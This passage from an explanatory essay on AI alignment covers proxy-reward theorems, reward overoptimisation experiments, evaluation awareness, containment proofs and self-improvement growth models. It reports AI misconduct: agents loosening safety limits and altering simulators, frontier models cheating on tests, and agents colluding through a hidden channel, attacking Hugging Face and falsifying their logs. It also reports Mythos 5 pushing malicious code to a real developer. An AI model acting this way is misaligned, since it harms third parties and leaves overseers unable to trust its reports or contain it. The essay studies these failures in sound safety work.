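Now suppose the agent optimises a proxy that counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The proxy score is excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch this failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

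An outcome in this example is the whole future record of what the agent observes, including every request, data feed and test log. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes. The agent is very unlikely to be able to achieve any particular record, so the proxy would have to include millions or billions of alternatives. That would take millions or billions of terabytes, far more than any training corpus.

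The terabytes per outcome seem the weaker half of this estimate. Recording an outcome may well take terabytes, but the KL factor includes only the bits needed to find a safe one. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, that takes only a few bits, however long the record is. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). That is conceivable, since almost every possible string of log data is gibberish, but nobody has measured b. The attainability half is stronger, because one in a billion is a very generous guess for an exact record of everything a grid's software will ever observe.

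### How much one verdict says about another

Someone who objects to a blackout on Tuesday will object to nearly the same blackout on Wednesday, so people don't need a separate verdict on every log file. Theorem 1 assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, which rules out this kind of inference. Its r* therefore resembles the arbitrary functions in Millidge's comparison, where knowing a thousand values doesn't help predict the next. If people's preferences followed from a rule that fits in a megabyte, a designer could send the rule, and a megabyte would be enough.

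Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Theorem 2 partly addresses it. They divide the outcomes into cells in which every outcome has the same reward, so one verdict settles a whole cell but gives no information about other cells. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the chance that a capable agent can reach some outcome in the cell.

They doubt that this helps much. If similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, reaching a cell is as hard as reaching any one of its members, and the bound stays the same. But suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a billion, independently of the others. The agent can then reach the cell about one time in a thousand, and the minimum drops from 291 megabytes to 291 bytes. Real outcomes presumably fall between these cases. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't show that a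 safe proxy must be enormous. The main open question about the result is still how far preferences generalise.

The bound would also become weak if the agent could always reach one acceptable outcome. In the toy case, a safe button in every room would make attainability 1 and lower the minimum to 2.3 bits. No exact record of the future is always reachable, but a broad cell such as "the agent switches itself off and people carry on as before" might be, if a designer could describe it without loopholes.

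The remaining assumptions limit which systems the theorems cover. The results don't apply to an agent trained to imitate human actions, because it has what Marklund and colleagues call a deontological objective, which scores the actions themselves. They also note that developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system does not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective during use, although it may behave as if it did. The theorems also describe a limiting case, because their agent knows its environment perfectly. A system at the end of an intelligence explosion might come close to that case, but the theorems don't establish how capable a system must be before the danger begins.

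Having enough bits does not make a proxy safe either. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give an example with three states: an ordinary state that takes a long time to leave, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal with a large reward M. A proxy that is exactly right about the ordinary state and the goal, but gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20, can ruin the result. If M is 100 and the ordinary state lasts 1,000 steps on average, an agent that keeps returning to the goal earns about 0.1 per step on either measure. If it stays on the stepping stone instead, it earns 5 per step from the proxy, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

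People produce this kind of error when they reward progress towards a goal as if it were the goal. Van Roy describes an agent trained on human choices to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent needed to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top of the ladder.

### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a uniform distribution over the policies that reach the do-nothing baseline. It may shift towards policies with higher proxy scores, but is penalised for the KL divergence from this starting distribution. A number λ, the optimisation pressure, sets how much the proxy score counts relative to the penalty. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it behaves increasingly like an unlimited optimiser.

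For any positive number of bits, however few, some proxy within that budget and some positive λ give an average result above the do-nothing baseline. The one condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of r* plus random noise. If η is the strength of the copy, then as λ rises from zero the true value initially grows at the rate

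η × (average variance in true value among the starting policies).

The noise cancels out on average, so even a very weak signal raises the agent's average true value at first. For example, suppose two equally likely starting policies have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, and the proxy has η = 0.1. The variance of the true values is 0.01, so their average rises from 0.5 at an initial rate of 0.001 per unit of λ.

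This supports Millidge's view that a limit on optimisation can be worth having, but it gives a designer very little help in choosing one. The theorem guarantees only that some λ works, and the gain may be tiny. It doesn't show where more pressure starts to do harm, and watching the proxy score doesn't reveal that either. The proof also relies on a conveniently chosen proxy. If a designer already has a reward model whose errors may depend on what people want, there is no guarantee that even light optimisation pressure on it helps.

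### The cost of agreeing on many values

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) reaches a related conclusion by modelling alignment as a conversation in which N participants, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, with high probability, their expected scores on every objective end up within ε of each other. Nayebi assumes the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so whatever is hard for them should be at least as hard for real people and machines.

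In the worst case, any method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives at least doubles the number of bits required, and multiplying the number of participants by ten multiplies it by at least a hundred. For one person and one AI system agreeing on 100 objectives to within a thousandth, the expression comes to about 4,000, times a constant that the notation leaves out. A requirement of that size is hardly a barrier, but it would become one if the number of objectives were astronomical, for instance if people needed a separate objective for every state of the world. Nayebi calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle and concludes that encoding all human values is intractable.

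A second bound also depends on D, the number of states each task can be in. It covers methods in which each message shifts beliefs by only a limited factor and the participants first reconcile their differing starting beliefs. For these methods, the requirement grows with M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. With a trillion states and ν = 0.1, the expression for the same two participants rises from 4,000 to about 40 trillion. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement eventually, so the obstacle is the amount of communication needed.

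Participants with limited computing power do much worse. If they learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, they can miss a dangerous situation that almost never comes up. In Nayebi's worst case, the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of states, and 100 states would take on the order of 10⁴³ samples. He concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. That seems too strong, because the result shows only that some rare, harmful states will go unchecked. Whether a system ever exploits them depends on how it searches and what it can reach.

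Nayebi's results are worst-case, meaning that some set of objectives and starting beliefs requires this much information, whereas Marklund and colleagues average over randomly drawn preferences. Nayebi also measures only the information needed to reach agreement and doesn't model what an agent does with an objective that is slightly wrong. Both results become much less demanding if designers ask for less. Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values that nearly everyone accepts and concentrating checks on the situations where safety matters most. His candidate for those values is corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it and switch it off.

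### Could pretraining supply the bits?

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want before anyone trains it on preferences. Human values could be complicated and still be largely deducible from that text. The designer would then need to add only a short specification of which part of the model's knowledge to use as its objective.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, which counts every bit about r* that reaches the proxy, including bits from pretraining. But it makes a requirement of 2.33 billion bits less worrying. People would need decades to supply that many bits by comparing answers, while a corpus of several terabytes could contain many times that amount if enough of the text is informative about preferences. Pretraining wouldn't supply enough information if the requirement were millions of terabytes.

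In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how short such pointers can be for ordinary tasks by looking for the shortest program that reaches a certain score when given a pretrained model. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for the model Olmo3-32B to solve 72.2% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Without help, none of the three pretrained models they tested got above 29.6%. On instruction-following, programs of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes brought all the models, which had trained on terabytes of text, to their best scores.

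However, the last few points of performance could require a large program. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score. Further training after pretraining greatly shortened the programs needed, though the developers had included data for these same tasks in that training.

So a few kilobytes can bring out abilities that took terabytes to learn. This makes the pretraining objection credible, but these tasks differ from specifying a safe objective in two ways. First, Vergara-Browne and colleagues could check every answer, whereas nobody has an answer key for human values. A pointer to "what people would approve of when asked" might look the same in every test as a pointer to what they actually want. Second, the study measured average performance on typical problems, but a proxy under strong optimisation has to be right about the outcomes it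 ranks highest, which may be nothing like the ones in the test.

### Learning preferences as the agent acts

All three theorems of Marklund and colleagues assume a proxy that never changes. They suggest continuing to update it instead. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and infer people's wishes from clues in the environment. In the room example, the designer would no longer have to prepare for a billion rooms, because the agent could ask about the one that had opened. Van Roy makes the same point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that knew it might have misunderstood him could have asked, "are you really sure? even food?"

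Some evidence suggests that learning this way needs much less data. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters while updating its reward model after every batch of 64 comparisons. Their method also uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000 collected in advance. Extrapolating, they expect their method to match with a million comparisons what the conventional method would achieve with a billion.

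A million choices carry at most a million bits, so if the extrapolation holds, most of the billion must have been redundant for this purpose. But a larger model simulated the human choices, and performance was how often that simulator preferred the new answers to the original model's. The experiment shows that well-chosen questions save a lot of labour, though it doesn't test whether they prevent the disasters that Marklund and colleagues describe.

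Marklund and colleagues have no theorem for continual learning and leave open when it would avert a catastrophe. Nayebi's general bound would still apply because it allows for back-and-forth conversation, but the bound is small when there are few objectives. Continual learning is difficult in practice because the agent must recognise its uncertainty before it does something irreversible, then wait for someone who can judge the answer. During a rapid intelligence explosion, people might not have time to answer.

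## What experiments and incidents show about proxies, tests and containment

To find out where a proxy fails, researchers need to know the true value of what it selects, and asking people at every step costs too much. In the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model to train and check proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

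### The rise and fall of the gold score

They optimised either by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The distance d from the original model is the square root of the KL divergence. With the original model's average score set to zero, the gold score R follows two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

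reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α reflects how much optimisation helps, and β how quickly the harm builds up. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

The next table shows the shapes using invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score.

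| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.91 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 10.3 | 106 | far below 0 | 1.55 (peak) |
| 28 | 786 | far below 0 | 0 |

With these values, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 answers. Reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence before it peaks, as it did in the real experiments, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, though it works well for a single method. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

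The curves show averages over many questions, and results on individual questions are less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among ten answers. The top answer among 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a gold score well below zero. The top answer among 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold model is itself a stand-in for people, and the experiment doesn't measure how far its scores differ from what people want.

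Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues also calculated what their curve implies if developers collect fresh feedback and train a new reward model at intervals during optimisation. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the gold score. At the reinforcement-learning peak in the table, four rounds would add about 2.1 to a score of 1.55. They did not test this, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Still, it gives a rough estimate of how much longer a proxy stays useful when people can correct it between rounds.

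*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same shape in methods that use no separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement-learning curve to their results, using GPT-4's judgement of the answers in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the average gain over the base policy is at most

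σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, and in practice it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. With p = 1, the most favourable case, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 7.1 nats, and 300,000 support about 13.3. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%. Doubling the budget to 26.6 nats would take about 180 billion comparisons.

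Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, although log M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, much like the first theorem of Marklund and colleagues, so it may be too pessimistic if preferences generalise well. The experiment used simulated preferences and only selected or reweighted existing answers. Within those limits, it suggests that developers cannot keep up with a rapidly strengthening optimiser just by collecting more comparisons in advance.

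### Abrupt changes in behaviour

A developer who could measure the gold score could stop near the peak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases with much less warning. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, but in some tests by training them longer or giving them finer control or better observations.

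In one traffic simulation, cars joined a highway from a ramp and an AI system drove some of them. The true goal was short commutes, and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

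More capable agents earned less true reward with five of the nine proxies. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Most of the proxies were strongly and positively correlated with the true reward, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem.

Capability did not always hurt. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points for distance, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start, where nothing could hit it.)

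These were small agents in simulations, and Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The traffic case does show that a more capable agent can find a strategy a weaker one never tries. Extrapolating a smooth trend from weaker agents would not have predicted that strategy.

### Cheating in frontier models

Developers now train models to complete long tasks and reward them when an automatic check passes. The check is a proxy, and a model can sometimes pass it without doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and counted any rule-breaking or disallowed shortcut as cheating. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, and when AISI asked them afterwards,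 they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI attributed the differences in cheating rates mainly to how developers had trained and aligned each model. This counts against a simple reading of Millidge's argument, in which every gain in capability makes the proxy worse. But AISI also warned that more capable models might cheat in ways nobody foresees or hide their cheating better.

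In its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Counting successes without checking for cheating would have overestimated what the agents could do.

Several measurements have improved from one model to the next. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks with no legitimate solution, where any "success" is a cheat. In November 2026 Anthropic also reported how often a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed computing environment) used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

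| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Reaching outside a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

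The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, and developers can clearly reduce these rates when they have a test for the behaviour and time to retrain. But progress has been uneven. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes overall misaligned behaviour as slightly worse than Opus 5's, though better than Mythos 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

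### Letting AI systems fix measurable failures

AI systems can now do some of that retraining. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the results.

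Each agent's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero unless it improved on every one. This makes the proxy harder to exploit. In a separate test, improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

The methods that ranked first in the main experiment also reduced all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always did better than the untreated model in longer, open-ended audits. They also outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, though the people, unlike the agents, could not test and revise their proposals.

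In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score from a noisy scorer. In terms of M = G + ξ, the agent was selecting only on the noise, ξ. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer.

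This is good evidence that a proxy can improve behaviour beyond the exact tests it contains, at least under modest optimisation. The evidence covers only failures that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which a model would go through in a self-improvement loop.

### What the impossibility proof rules out

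A developer who distrusts tests might look for a mathematical guarantee of containment. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which later appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that no general guarantee can exist. Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof has four steps:

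1. Suppose someone has a checker that always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Applying the checker to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since that is impossible in general, the checker cannot exist.

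Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so no algorithm could determine in every case whether it would do harm.

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It counts a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise, which requires sorting harmful programs from harmless ones without error. The theorem does not rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it cannot verify, including many harmless ones. The second step of the proof assumes that a program running in isolation can't hurt anyone, so the proof is not evidence that isolation fails.

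Engineers also need to check only the system they have built, and they can design it to be easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They deny that this helps with superintelligence, because a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input.

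They are probably right that such a machine can't be verified as a whole, since "harms people" has no precise definition that a proof could use. But this difficulty is a practical one, and it is smaller for the container than for the system inside. Someone could prove, without predicting anything about the AI, that a particular piece of software never passes data to the internet. Whether containers hold therefore depends mostly on how people build and run them.

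### When a model suspects a test

Tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

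A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic tried to measure how often it does by examining the model's internal workings as well as its words. It found that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

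A low average rate of misbehaviour can guarantee little when a model suspects a test in almost every scenario. If a model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, misbehaved in 3.1% of all scenarios, and did so only when it suspected nothing, it would misbehave in about 78% of the remaining 4% (3.1 ÷ 4). The 96% and 3.1% figures come from different tests of Mythos 5.2, so this is not an estimate of how that model behaves.

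An incident at AISI shows that suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity evaluations with seven models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press a developer into accepting it. The developer refused, and AISI (2026) found that no harm resulted.

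Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attack did not fall when the researchers edited the model's notes to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

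Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. This seems right, because a model that behaves badly in a real situation it mistakes for a simulation does real damage. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Until someone separates those two causes, the 3.1% in the sandbox tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

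### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known failure of containment also began with a test. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

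About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

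The agents' apparent motive was to get a passing score. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks were accidentally impossible, because the target program could not be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the correct final answers. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any answer reached in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

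OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting their answers, so the attack was aimed at a proxy that existed only in their reasoning. No one could have predicted the attack from the real scoring rule alone.

Cooperation made the agents more capable. Some coordinated the work of hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. METR thinks they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, over 90% joined it, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report posted on LessWrong, quotes one agent that called another's actions malicious and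 decided not to take part.

The agents gained access to private databases and code at Hugging Face. To fool the scorer, they also tried falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. The attack slowed on 12 July when many runs stopped at once, probably for an unrelated technical reason. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI reported that agents compromised parts of its own systems over the following week, and it later deactivated the research model.

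METR's account has limits. The agents' records were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of them. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information. One reader on LessWrong argued that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. These limits cast little doubt on the basic facts, but the explanation of the agents' motives is less certain than the count of messages.

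In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite it as an example of AI systems getting past containment. They warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, where nobody could easily shut them down.

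The incident supports Millidge's view that people design containment to withstand attempts of limited strength. It also shows that containment can fail without superintelligence or self-improvement. But ordinary measures still worked against these agents, because they depended on computers that other people controlled and lost their access when Hugging Face withdrew it.

### From limited systems to an unlimited one

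Failures in today's systems are better evidence about an unlimited optimiser than successes are. If the July agents could escape OpenAI's isolation, a more capable system could escape it too, unless someone had closed the gaps. But a container that holds today's agents may not hold stronger ones, which can try routes that weaker agents never find. The success of the automated researchers' fixes is similarly limited evidence, because a model 4.7 times larger is a small step compared with an intelligence explosion.

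Fitted curves don't settle the matter either. The best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues ended at about 10 nats. With the invented values in the table above, the gold score would return to zero only at 25 nats, which would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers. Beyond that, the score predicted by the formula keeps falling without limit. If a proxy's errors are independent of quality, though, selection can never do worse than choosing at random. So either the errors depend on quality, or the curve must level off beyond the data. The difference hardly matters at 10 nats, but an unlimited optimiser would produce a useless result if the curve levels off and a catastrophic one if it keeps falling.

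Newer models cheat less partly because developers saw what one model did wrong and changed how they trained the next. People would have little time for that during a rapid intelligence explosion, though automated researchers might partly compensate by correcting models faster. Chen and colleagues expect such corrections to become harder, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each attempted fix would then take days to test, while capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, might continue to advance without slowing.

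## The self-improvement loop and whether it accelerates

The faster one round of self-improvement leads to the next, the less time people would have to correct a system between rounds. In each round, AI systems do research and find better software (algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model). Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then do the next round.

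Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the loop with a numerical example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy discoveries are gone, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the loop speeds up.

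Discoveries get harder whether the loop accelerates or fades. The workforce doubles each round, so the loop accelerates if the work needed for the next doubling rises by less than a factor of two, and fades if it rises by more.

The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. This assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

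### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. Let A be the quality of the software and L the effective amount of research labour. Then

rate of progress in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. One would usually expect a smaller gain, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

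The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the same effort always improves the software by the same percentage. At β = 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as much research output as the one before.

Once AI systems do all the research, the software determines the labour. On a fixed amount of compute C,

L = C × A,

because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the first equation gives

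rate of progress in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β),

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, because better software then raises the growth rate. Progress continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Here r always means the ratio λ/β, whereas Ord's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both notations. Away from it, the two numbers are equal only when β = 1. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

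The next table shows how long successive doublings take for three values of r. It assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days, close to the month that Eth and Davidson use in their illustration. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
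| 2nd | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| 3rd | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| 4th | 73 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| 5th | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 10th | 435 days | 30 days | 4 days |
| Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) | 4.4 years | 300 days | 131 days |

At r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula fits infinitely many of them into about 145 days. No real process could do that, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The model can indicate whether progress would speed up at first, but not where the acceleration would end.

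Software can also improve rapidly when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, it improves 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson's very rough guess is that this is similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from more and better hardware. But it would happen when AI systems could already do all the work of AI researchers.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems do all the research. They count how many times software quality doubled in the past for each doubling of the total human effort put into it. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs and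 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form.

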